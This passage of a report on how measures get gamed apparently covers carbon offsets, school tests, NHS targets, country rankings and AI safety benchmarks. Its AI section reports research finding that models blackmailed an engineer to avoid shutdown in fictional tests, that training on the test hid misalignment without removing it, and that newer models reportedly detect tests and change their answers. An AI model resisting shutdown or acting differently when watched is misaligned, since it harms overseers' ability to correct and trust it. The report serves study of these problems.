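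When a government lets capped firms use offsets, compliance again depends partly on a hypothetical baseline. The European Union's trading system accepted more than 560 million credits from Joint Implementation. Yeo reports an estimate that these credits may have undermined the system's emissions target by 400 million tonnes.

### Can offsets be fixed?

Romm and colleagues conclude that many of the most popular kinds of offset have "intractable quality problems". Lezak, a co-author, told the Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment that the failures were "not due to a few bad apples" and that incremental changes would not solve them. Their case rests partly on the fact that critics have warned about overcrediting for more than two decades, yet each new programme has had the same trouble. The designers of California's programme knew about the CDM's failures and tried to avoid them, but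 researchers found large-scale overcrediting there too.

Broekhoff and colleagues reply that markets don't have to be perfect to be useful. In their view, crediting programmes adopted lenient rules because they also wanted to attract investment, hold down costs and please particular constituencies. Stricter rules would improve quality but would also exclude some good projects. On this account, the record comes from markets where nobody insisted on quality, so it is weaker evidence of what would happen if a government did.

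The two sides partly agree. Broekhoff and colleagues accept that low quality has been widespread, and Romm and colleagues accept a few kinds of project, including landfill gas capture, some clean cookstoves and some ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air. Machines that remove carbon dioxide have an advantage because almost nobody would run one without payment, so the baseline is close to zero. But these engineered removals made up only 0.05% of the credits that the four largest independent programmes issued in 2025.

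Removals can be mismeasured too. Norway's Sleipner site, which stores carbon dioxide under the North Sea, overreported the amount it stored by about 30% between 2017 and 2021 because of faulty equipment. Engineers can find and correct that kind of error, but nobody can observe what would have happened to a forest without the project protecting it. Romm and colleagues have the stronger argument for project types with highly uncertain baselines, such as avoided deforestation. The reformers could still be right about a short list of projects whose effects people can measure.

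A simpler change would reduce the damage from bad credits without making them more accurate. Under a contribution claim, a company pays for a project but doesn't count the credits against its own emissions. In the factory example, the buyer would still pay for 80 tonnes and get 20, but it would emit nothing extra, so total emissions would fall from 100 tonnes to 80 instead of rising to 160. The inflated baseline would still waste the buyer's money, but it would no longer harm the climate. Few buyers have chosen this option so far, perhaps because it gives them less to advertise.

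### What makes a measure easy to game

A measure is easier to exaggerate when it relies on estimates that a meter could replace. Cookstove projects show this because different methods credit the same kind of project. Gold Standard's metered method records stove or fuel use directly, and Gill-Wiehl and colleagues found that it had the lowest risk of overcrediting. But accurate readings can't fix a bad baseline, as the plant in Perm showed. An index of existential-risk reduction would have the same problem.

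Designers can sometimes make up for an uncertain baseline by setting it low. Older CDM methods for nitric acid plants, which emit the greenhouse gas nitrous oxide, risked giving too many credits. Probst and colleagues report that a newer method probably gives fewer credits than the plants' emission cuts justify. Plants that make real cuts lose some income, but buyers can trust that each credit stands for at least a tonne of avoided emissions. A low baseline is easier to set for a standard industrial process than for a forest, where the risk of clearing depends on roads, prices and politics.

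Letting developers choose how to estimate a baseline can also inflate credits, even when every approved method is fair. Suppose a programme approves four methods, each right on average, with independent errors of about 20%. A developer who always uses the highest of the four estimates will overstate the baseline by about 21% on average. In the factory example, this would raise the baseline from 100 to 121, and the factory would receive 41 credits for cutting 20 tonnes. Developers can often also choose their registry and auditor, and whether to take part at all.

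It also matters whether the people who approve a result lose anything if it is false. Under Joint Implementation, governments could approve their own projects, and 97% of credits were issued without international review. The quality of the credits still varied widely by country. Yeo reports that researchers had significant concerns about more than 80% of the credits from Russia and Ukraine but rated 70% of Poland's and 97% of Germany's as sound.

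Germany and Poland had tougher targets than Russia and Ukraine, according to Wild Singapore News' *Major UNFCCC carbon trading scheme hit by serious corruption allegations* (2015). If Germany or Poland sold a credit for a reduction that never happened, it had to make up the tonne elsewhere. Russia and Ukraine had enough spare allowances to sell such credits without making up the difference. The Paris Agreement is meant to give every seller the same incentive as Germany by requiring countries to add the tonnes they sell back to their own emissions record. But each country sets its own target, and a government that sets an easy one can still approve worthless credits with little need to make up the tonnes elsewhere.

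## Does adding more indicators protect an index? Evidence from schools, hospitals and country rankings

A carbon credit reduces a project to one number, so a developer only has to exaggerate that number. An obvious remedy is to reward several measures at once. Manheim expects extra measures to protect work that people would otherwise neglect, while Hanson worries that they leave more room for gaming. Schools, hospitals and governments have worked under broad sets of indicators, and researchers have checked some of the results against outside evidence.

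### Two subjects that rose together

In the 1990s Texas tested its pupils in reading and mathematics in most grades, and in writing, science and social studies in some. Pupils had to pass the test, known as TAAS, to graduate from high school. The scores also affected how the state judged teachers and principals, and sometimes what they earned. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle".

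Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared these gains with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that carries no rewards. NAEP is given to a sample of schools, each pupil answers only some of the questions, and teachers don't give the test to their own classes. Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations on the state test but only 0.13 on NAEP. Black and Hispanic pupils gained as much as 0.49 on the state test, while pupils of colour gained 0.15 on NAEP. If NAEP is the better guide, more than half of the gain on the state test did not reflect better reading. The gap between black and white pupils also shrank quickly on the state test but grew slightly on NAEP.

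Klein and colleagues suspect that schools coached pupils narrowly for the test. Texas released the questions after each test, and the next year's questions looked much the same. Such coaching can raise several scores at once, because a pupil who learns the format of the mathematics test also learns something about the format of the reading test.

They found a hint of this in 20 Texas schools, where they gave about 2,000 fifth-graders separate tests a few weeks after the state test. The table shows how closely the schools' average scores moved together (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship).

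| Pair of tests | Correlation across schools |
|---|---|
| State mathematics and state reading | 0.85 |
| Separate mathematics and separate multiple-choice science | 0.78 |
| State reading and separate mathematics | 0.21 |
| State mathematics and separate mathematics | 0.02 |

A school's state mathematics score gave almost no indication of how it would do on another mathematics test. An official who looked only at the state's two tests would have missed this, because they agreed with each other. Klein and colleagues warn that these 20 schools may be unusual, and Lorence's later *Texas TAAS Scores Revisited* suggests that they were. It used data on all eligible Texas pupils and found moderate to high correlations between the state scores and another test of reading and mathematics. The comparison with NAEP is stronger evidence of score inflation than the results from the 20 schools because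 it covers the whole state.

Schools can also raise every score by changing who sits the test. During this period, Texas excluded more pupils with disabilities, held more pupils back a year and had more dropouts. Klein and colleagues note that these changes may have inflated even the NAEP gains. Testing more subjects doesn't prevent this, because the absent pupils would have lowered the average in all of them.

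Texas pupils did learn more in some subjects. Education Week (2000) reports an analysis in which Texas and North Carolina made the largest average gains of any state across the seven NAEP tests held from 1990 to 1996. Some of Texas's gain came before its testing programme was fully running. Klein and colleagues also found that fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP rose faster in Texas than the national average. The economists Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob later estimated that No Child Left Behind, the 2002 law that extended this kind of accountability to every state, had raised fourth-graders' NAEP mathematics scores by about 0.23 standard deviations by 2007. They found no gain in reading.

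### The pass mark and the answer sheet

Many school systems count the pupils who pass instead of averaging their scores. Suppose the pass mark is 50 and three pupils would score 20, 48 and 90. Two more marks for the middle pupil would raise the school's pass rate from a third to two thirds, while twenty-five more for the weakest would leave it unchanged. In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), the economists Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach found results in Chicago that fit this incentive. After the city and then the federal government introduced such rules, scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest. English secondary schools likewise concentrated on pupils at the border between grades C and D when league tables counted grades of C or better.

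Adding subjects does not solve this problem if every subject has a pass mark. A measure that gives some credit for each pupil's progress works better, because a school then has a reason to help the pupil who scored 20.

Outright cheating also occurred. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for Chicago classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose pupils gave suspiciously similar strings of answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. The city then let them retest some classes under closer supervision. Scores fell sharply in the suspected classes, while classes they had identified as well taught kept their gains. The retest separated good teaching from cheating because nobody had been able to prepare for it.

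### Fifty kinds of target, one star rating

From 2001 the English National Health Service (NHS) rated each of its organisations, called trusts, from zero to three stars. The rating combined about 50 kinds of target, and officials designated a few of them as "key". Managers of poorly rated trusts risked public embarrassment and dismissal. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) call the system "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet planning.

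Waiting times fell. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department, and by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. A target dating from 1996 required ambulance services to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but some managed only 40% in 1999–2000. After the target became part of the star ratings, even the slowest service reached nearly 70%. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, compared the countries of the United Kingdom, which all had this target, and found that England was the only one to tie it to a star rating and the only one to meet it.

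Official figures could improve because hospitals gave better care or because they got better at gaming the figures. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, tried to separate the two for planned operations. England lowered its maximum wait in steps from 18 months in 2001 to six months at the end of 2005, and it could dismiss managers who missed the target. Scotland had no comparable regime, so the researchers used it to estimate what would have happened in England without one.

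| Outcome | Estimated effect in England |
|---|---|
| Average wait | 13 days shorter |
| Wait that 10% of patients exceeded | 55 days shorter |
| Planned admissions | 11% higher |
| Emergency admissions | No significant change |
| Length of stay in hospital | No significant change |
| Deaths within 30 days, all admissions | 0.33 percentage points lower |

Together, these results are hard to explain by gaming alone. Striking patients off the list would have shortened reported waits without increasing admissions, and rushing patients through would have shortened their stays. The lower death rate is good evidence that the targets did not cause widespread deaths, but weaker evidence that they saved lives, since the two countries' health services also changed in other ways. Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009) made a similar comparison with Wales in *Naming & Shaming* and also found that the English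 regime shortened waits.

The emergency target may have saved lives. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found that it cut affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes and reduced mortality by 14%. Doctors also gave these patients more treatment and admitted more of them. A target is safer when it measures something that is itself good for people, and ill people generally benefit from seeing a doctor sooner.

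### What the hospitals did to reach them

Trusts also gamed the targets, and Bevan and Hood collected the evidence from inspections, audits and surveys:

- A third of ambulance services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under eight minutes. Their records showed a spike at eight minutes and very few responses just after it.
- Some emergency departments left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls.
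- Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when officials measured emergency waits.
- One target required hospitals to find a bed for emergency patients within 12 hours of admission, so some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

In the most serious case, an eye hospital met its target for new outpatients without falsifying any figures, by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. None of the measures that Propper and colleagues used would have revealed this, because the patients didn't die and weren't necessarily admitted.

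Fifty kinds of target did not cover everything that mattered, and a hospital could get a good star rating despite having a terrible department. One study that Bevan and Hood cite found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult critical care. They also point out that the children's heart unit in Bristol, whose very high death rate caused a national scandal in the 1990s, would not have lowered its hospital's star rating.

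Propper and colleagues roughly estimated how much of the improvement in planned operations was real. They compared English hospitals by the share of waiting patients who were about to exceed the limit. When that share rose by one percentage point, an average hospital admitted about 40 more patients in a quarter. It also removed 14 more from the list and suspended eight more, whose waiting time then stopped counting. Most of the response seems to have been real work, since admissions outnumbered removals and suspensions, some of which were proper.

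Patients' accounts provide a check on the waiting times that emergency departments report. Hospitals reported in 2004–05 that they had dealt with 96% of patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said the same. The survey figure had still risen from 69% two years earlier, so patients did notice an improvement, though a smaller one than the official figures suggested.

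Bevan and Hood blame much of the gaming on an "audit hole". The trusts supplied most of the figures officials used to judge them, and nobody audited those figures systematically. Auditors who spot-checked 41 trusts in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Ministers had little reason to look harder, since they too wanted to report success. Bevan and Hood recommend regular data audits, some randomness in what officials check, and more in-person visits. They doubt that abandoning targets would have been better. In *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, Bevan (2009) concluded that they had not.

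### Paying hospitals to shorten the list

The same difficulty has returned with the current English target, which requires hospitals to start treatment within 18 weeks of referral for 92% of patients. *NHS likely to fall ‘a long way short’ of waiting times target* (Kirby, 2026) reports that hospitals have not met it for about a decade, and that only about 65% of waits are now under 18 weeks. The total number of waits has fallen, but hospitals can shorten the list either by treating people or by "validating" it, which means removing entries that should not be there, such as duplicates and patients who no longer want treatment.

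In 2025 the government began paying £33 for each wait, above an agreed baseline, that hospitals closed through validation. It disclosed this in answers to MPs' questions, which Stuart Andrew, an opposition MP, sent to the statistics regulator as *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (2026). The payments came to £32.5 million in 2025–26, enough for almost a million closed waits if the rate stayed the same all year. The health department said it did not hold central figures on how many entries validation had removed.

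Removing duplicates helps hospitals see who still needs care, but a hospital is paid the same if it wrongly removes someone who missed a letter. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026) offers some reassurance. It calculates that entries leaving the list without a recorded end to the wait have made up 14% of all removals since 2021, down from 17% before the pandemic. At least 73% of these cases in 2025 involved some hospital care. Sky News' *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour* attributes nearly one fifth of the recent improvement to non-clinical activity.

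These figures make it unlikely that the fall is entirely an illusion. They don't show how many people hospitals later put back on the list. They also can't show how many people hospitals removed wrongly, because validated entries may also appear among the ordinary completed cases. In July 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation told Andrew that the published figures did not yet clearly separate patients who had received treatment from those removed without it.

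### Ten topics, one ranking

From 2003 the World Bank published *Doing Business*, an annual comparison of business regulation. The last edition, for 2020, ranked 190 economies on ten topics, including starting a company, getting electricity, paying taxes and enforcing a contract. Local lawyers, accountants and officials described what the rules required of a standard firm, usually in the country's largest city. The Bank turned most of the answers into a score:

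score = 100 × (worst − y) / (worst − best)

Here y is the country's figure, such as the number of days to register a company, and "worst" and "best" are benchmarks. The Bank averaged the scores within each topic, gave all ten topics equal weight and ranked countries by the total.

Governments took the ranking seriously. In 2012 President Vladimir Putin ordered that Russia rise from 120th place to 20th by 2018, and Russia reached 28th in the last edition. India climbed from 142nd to 63rd in five years, though the index covered only Delhi and Mumbai. In *The Power of Ranking* (2019), the political scientists Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found that governments chose reforms to improve their rank.

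The formula made some reforms especially attractive. Some countries required a new company to deposit a minimum amount of capital, and this requirement made up a quarter of the score for starting a company. Countries that demanded at least four times the average annual income got the worst score, and abolishing the rule added 2.5 points to their total out of 100. A government could do this by amending one law, whereas making the courts honest would have taken years and might not have raised the total at all.

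Many of these reforms probably helped, since a pointless deposit keeps poor people from starting companies. But all ten topics relied mainly on what the rules said, and in many countries officials apply the rules selectively. In *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (2015), the economists Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared *Doing Business* with the Bank's own surveys of firms. They found that the official time for a permit or licence was a poor guide to how long firms actually waited. Firms in the same country also reported very different waits, which suggests that connections mattered more than the law. Adding more topics of the same kind would not have captured this.

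The ranking ended because of how the Bank handled its data. In August 2020 the Bank suspended publication after finding irregularities, and a review that December identified four affected countries: China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. In 2021 WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the Bank to investigate, reported that senior leaders had pressed staff in 2017 to improve China's position. The draft ranked China 85th. Staff changed data in three of the ten topics, which raised China's score by less than one point and moved it to 78th, the same rank as the year before. At the time, the Bank was asking its member governments, including China, for more capital.

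The law firm also described changes to the 2020 edition that helped Saudi Arabia replace Jordan at the top of the list of most improved countries. Kristalina Georgieva, who was the Bank's chief executive in 2017, denied wrongdoing. By then she led the International Monetary Fund, whose board said the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role. The Bank ended *Doing Business* in September 2021.

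Using dozens of indicators did not protect against this, because one organisation controlled them all. It may have made it easier, since staff could make small changes in several places without making any single figure look odd. The Bank also had a conflict of interest like the one at carbon registries, because it sold advice to governments on improving their business rules. In 2021 a panel of outside academics said that it should not take money for coaching countries it was scoring.

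Its successor, Business Ready or B-READY, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It also has ten topics, but the design differs in several ways:

- It scores the rules, the public services that support them and how well both work in practice.
- It asks firms about their experience as well as asking experts about the law.
- It publishes detailed data and methods so that outsiders can reproduce the scores.
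- It does not combine everything into one overall ranking.

The survey of firms is probably the most valuable addition, because a government can change a law more easily than it can change what thousands of businesses report. Outside researchers should also find it easier to spot altered scores. The lack of an overall ranking is weaker protection, since any journalist can average the published scores. B-READY is too new for anyone to know how governments will respond to it.

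### Do several measures keep the goal in view?

People can lose sight of a goal even when nobody cheats. Surrogation is accounting researchers' term for the tendency to treat a measure as if it were the thing it measures, as when a manager comes to think of the customer survey score as customer satisfaction. It resembles what Nguyen calls value capture, but researchers have studied surrogation in controlled experiments.

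In *Lost in Translation* (2012), Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler found that managers paid based on a measure of their firm's strategy were more likely to confuse the measure with the strategy. Some did so even when raising the measure worked against the strategy. Pay does not fully explain the confusion, which persisted when the experimenters removed the incentive, and even when raising the measure would have cost the managers money.

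Managers paid on several measures of the same strategy showed less of this confusion than those paid on one, perhaps because several imperfect measures remind people that none of them is the goal. This is the best experimental support for a broader index, but it concerns only what managers believe. A manager who understands that the survey score is not customer satisfaction may still manipulate the score for a bonus.

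Pay is also only part of the problem, since a later experiment by Paul Black and colleagues found that managers could start to surrogate as soon as they saw a measure, even when their pay did not depend on it. Other remedies work on the people instead of the index. In a second study, Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that managers surrogated less if they had helped to choose the strategy, though discussing it without choosing did not seem to be enough. Jeremiah Bentley found that letting people explain their decisions in words also reduced surrogation. A funder could apply both findings cheaply by involving grantees in setting the goal and asking for a written account alongside the scores.

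### When an extra indicator helps

An extra indicator is most useful when the easiest way to fake one of the others would not improve it. Waiting times and admissions are a good pair, because striking patients off a list shortens waits without adding admissions. The text of a law and the experience of firms are another good pair. Reading and mathematics scores in Texas were a poor pair, because coaching and excluding weak pupils could raise both. A designer should therefore start with the likely ways to cheat and, for each one, look for an indicator it would not improve.

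Adding indicators also helps when the designer already knows what people are neglecting. A target for follow-up appointments would have given the eye hospital a reason not to cancel them. But someone would have had to think of that target first, and the harm became known only because staff recorded incidents that no target covered.

The most informative indicators in these cases had no rewards attached. NAEP scores revealed the inflation in Texas, retests exposed cheating in Chicago, and patients' answers were less favourable to emergency departments than the hospitals' own figures. Braganza (2019) argues more generally, in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, that measures with little role in a competition are not worth corrupting, so they can show how far the main measure has drifted. Klein and colleagues recommend regular "audit testing" on this principle.

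Such a check is hard to keep reliable once penalties depend on it. If Texas had cut a school's funding whenever its NAEP results fell behind its state results, schools would have started to coach pupils for NAEP. The federal test would still have had some protection, because it samples schools and gives each pupil only some of the questions. Independent data collection matters just as much, because if hospitals had run the patient survey themselves, they could have influenced its results too.

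A funder of existential-risk reduction could copy much of this. It could reward some indicators, leave others out of the formula, and have a separate organisation collect the others. If rewarded inspections rose while an unrewarded, anonymous survey showed laboratory staff becoming more afraid to report accidents, the funder would have good reason to investigate. This check would still be weaker than the one in Texas, because NAEP tests reading, the skill the state wanted to improve, whereas a survey of laboratory staff is only another proxy for the risk. If two proxies diverge, the funder learns that at least one is misleading but not which one, and both could be wrong even if they agree.

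## Do existing measures of catastrophic risk track the risk?

An index can be inaccurate even before anyone games it. Several organisations already publish measures that come close to an index of existential-risk reduction: scores for countries' epidemic readiness, safety tests for AI systems, report cards for AI companies, and the Doomsday Clock. For some of these, there is enough outside evidence to tell whether a failure comes from poor validity or from people optimising for the number.

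### The Global Health Security Index and Covid-19

The Global Health Security Index scores countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, developed it with Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit. Its six categories are prevention, detection and reporting, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms (such as agreements between neighbouring countries), and the "risk environment". The risk environment includes inequality, trust in official health advice and government effectiveness.

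The first edition of the Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, ranked the United States first, the United Kingdom second and New Zealand 35th. Covid-19 appeared within three months. The two top-ranked countries went on to have some of the highest death rates in the rich world, and New Zealand had one of the lowest.

No government had time to change anything to raise its score, so if the index failed in 2020, the cause was poor validity rather than Goodhart distortion.

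At first, the Global Health Security Index seemed to predict COVID-19 outcomes poorly. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared deaths per million people up to July 2020 with both the index and the Joint External Evaluation, a World Health Organization assessment of the same capacities. The two measures correlated strongly with each other (0.82) but only weakly with deaths (0.31 and 0.37). The correlations with deaths were positive, so countries with better scores tended to record slightly more deaths. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* reached the conclusion in its title for the mostly rich countries of the OECD. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* cites a study of 195 countries that also found the index predicted responses poorly.

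But a country's recorded deaths are themselves a proxy for its actual deaths. A well-prepared country tests more people, so it finds more of its cases. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimate that high-income countries recorded 74.6% of their Covid deaths up to the end of 2021, while sub-Saharan Africa recorded 8.8%. If 1,000 people per million died in a well-prepared country and 2,000 per million in a badly prepared one, then at those rates the first would report 746 deaths per million and the second 176. The well-prepared country would appear to have about four times the death rate of the other, when its actual rate was half as high.

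Age also distorts the comparison. About 80% of the people who died were 60 or older, and the countries with the best scores tend to have older populations.

After Ledesma and colleagues corrected for under-reporting, age and national income, a 10% higher score was associated with a 15.7% lower death rate in the first 100 days after a country's first case. At 300 days the figure was 10.3%, on the edge of statistical significance. In *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) likewise concluded that the reversed result was largely an artefact of misclassified deaths, older populations and the epidemic's earlier arrival in developed countries.

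The result also depends on the date chosen. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. The correlation between score and death rate was +0.52 early in the pandemic, had vanished by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. By then, higher-scoring countries tended to have lower death rates, as the index's designers would have hoped.

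The index therefore probably has some validity, but the case is weaker than the corrected figures make it look. Ledesma and colleagues mainly used the 2021 edition, which appeared after the pandemic had begun, so their main result is not a true prediction. Their totals for infections and deaths are estimates from a statistical model, not direct counts. One of the team works at the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Researchers also looked for corrections after the first results were the opposite of what a valid index would produce. Each correction is reasonable, but people look less hard for problems in results they like.

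Some parts of the index also seem to predict the completeness of infection records far better than others. A 10% higher score for risk environment was associated with a 27% more complete record, while the score for international norms had no detectable association. These figures concern record-keeping, not deaths, but they are consistent with the suspicion that much of what the index measures is general government competence.

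Governments know in advance what later editions will measure, so one that wants a better rank can write an emergency plan or sign an agreement with a neighbour, much as countries amended their company law to climb the World Bank's ranking. The Covid studies can't show whether any government has done this.

Although Covid-19 infected people in every country and killed millions, researchers needed more than a year to establish whether a better score on the index was associated with more deaths or fewer. A funder who judged the index in the summer of 2020 would probably have rejected a measure that had some value.

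### AI safety scores that rise with capability

AI developers test their systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Some benchmarks measure general ability, while others are supposed to measure safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the safety scores provide any information that the ability scores do not.

They collected the results of 26 chatbots on 12 tests of general ability, including school mathematics and medical exam questions. They then used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the weighted sum of the 12 results that best separated the chatbots. This sum captured 71% of the variation, so they used it as each chatbot's capability score. They adjusted every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant safer, ranked the chatbots by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the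 two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order and −100% means the reverse.

| Benchmark | What a high score should indicate | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Accurate answers about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 79% |
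| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts that try to get round safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −67% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

The ability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. By that standard, the first four safety benchmarks are hard to distinguish from tests of general ability. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the benchmarks they examined had this problem. A developer can raise scores on such benchmarks by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

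A benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still be valid, since a larger model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better in that respect. As with the Indian wind farms, the problem is that the improvement would have come anyway, so a funder who pays for it gets nothing extra. The same growth in capability also gives models more of the knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, so a company could improve on half of its safety tests while its products became more dangerous.

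Nor does a low correlation show that a benchmark is good. Random numbers wouldn't correlate with capability either.

Calibration provides a clear example of how a sensible measure can go wrong. A model is well calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. The Brier score, which forecasters also use, combines two things:

Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

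This version applies to a model that always reports the same confidence. Lower scores are better. The first term measures calibration, and the second mostly rewards being right.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| B | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 |
| C | 95% | 80% | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Model C has the best Brier score but is the only miscalibrated model. Ren and colleagues found that ranking real chatbots by Brier score was almost the same as ranking them by accuracy (a 95.5% correlation), while calibration error alone had a correlation with accuracy of only 20%. The Brier score still works for comparing methods on one model, where accuracy barely changes.

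Targeting makes these validity problems worse. Developers choose which benchmarks to report, and those that improve with every new model are the most attractive. BBQ Disambiguated, for example, has a 77% correlation with capability. Its designers intended it as a point of comparison for their real test of bias, but Ren and colleagues note that Google DeepMind has reported it as a safety result. They expect the same pressure on researchers who want grants for safety work. They also doubt that rules about proper use will hold, because earlier researchers proposed robustness measures that adjusted for general ability, and later work moved away from them.

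The figures are out of date, since the most capable models on the published list, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B, are far less capable than current ones. Ren and colleagues suspected that some older robustness tests had measured something distinct from capability in earlier models but had since become tests of capability. Someone would have to repeat the analysis for each generation of models. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting the correlation with capability for every new safety benchmark.

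### Training on the test

Anthropic has studied what happens when a developer trains directly on a safety test. In 2025, it found that AI models, including its own, sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to fix this, mostly in experiments on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.

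They first generated thousands of similar dilemmas, kept about 10,000 responses in which the model behaved well, and trained the model on them. The rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

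Training on these dilemmas almost eliminated the problem on the test itself, but did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of automated audits of other situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to remove it.

This is as clear a case of Goodhart distortion as any in the evidence on AI. Before the training, the tests exposed a real gap, which Kutasov and colleagues attribute to earlier safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and rarely covered models acting on their own with software tools. After the training, a low score no longer meant the same thing. Anthropic could see the change only because it had a second measure it had not trained on, much as the federal reading test exposed inflated scores in Texas.

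A released model shows the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas of this kind, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. Opus 4.5 also benefited from other improvements, so this comparison is less controlled than the experiments.

Kutasov and colleagues did better on both measures when they trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. These conversations look very different from the test, where the model itself has to choose. Yet this training matched the best earlier test result with about one twenty-eighth as much data and produced the best overall result on the audits. A higher score is more likely to reflect a real improvement when the training doesn't resemble the test.

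The audits are also proxies, which Anthropic designed and ran on its own models. Kutasov and colleagues accept that they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations that no evaluation covers. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a news digest, OpenAI says that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. This can make a test misleading even if nobody has trained on it.

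### Report cards for AI companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the closest thing to an existential-risk index for companies, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The fourth and latest edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators include safety benchmarks, dangerous-capability tests and protection for whistleblowers.

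The institute's staff collect the evidence, mostly from public documents, and send each company a survey of 35 questions. Seven outside experts then give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best, and can weigh the indicators within a domain however they like. The institute converts the letters to numbers (A is 4, B is 3 and so on), averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the six domains.

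| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D− |

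Reviewers don't apply a fixed formula, so they can mark a company down if they notice that a policy exists only on paper. They found, for instance, that Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy but had enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a critic. This discretion makes the grades less consistent, because two reviewers can weigh the same facts differently. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagree.

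The weights between domains are fixed, however. Existential safety and information sharing each count for a sixth of the total, and every company did better on information sharing. If Z.ai raised its information-sharing grade from a D to Anthropic's B+, its overall score would rise by 0.38 and its overall grade would go from D− to D, even if it did nothing more about catastrophic risk. One of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

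The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor safety and poor transparency are hard to tell apart because companies decide what to disclose. The institute can't check most claims independently, and it leaves out some important practices, such as how well companies protect their models from theft, because companies rarely publish the details. These problems would limit the validity of the grades even if no company cared about its grade.

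But the institute wants companies to care about their scores. It says in its summary that the index is meant to counter commercial incentives by ["creating reputational pressure"], and its website lists ways for companies to raise their future scores ["with relatively modest effort"]. The advice for Mistral includes improving its weak results on safety benchmarks, which the company might do just by making its models more capable, if Ren and colleagues' findings still hold.

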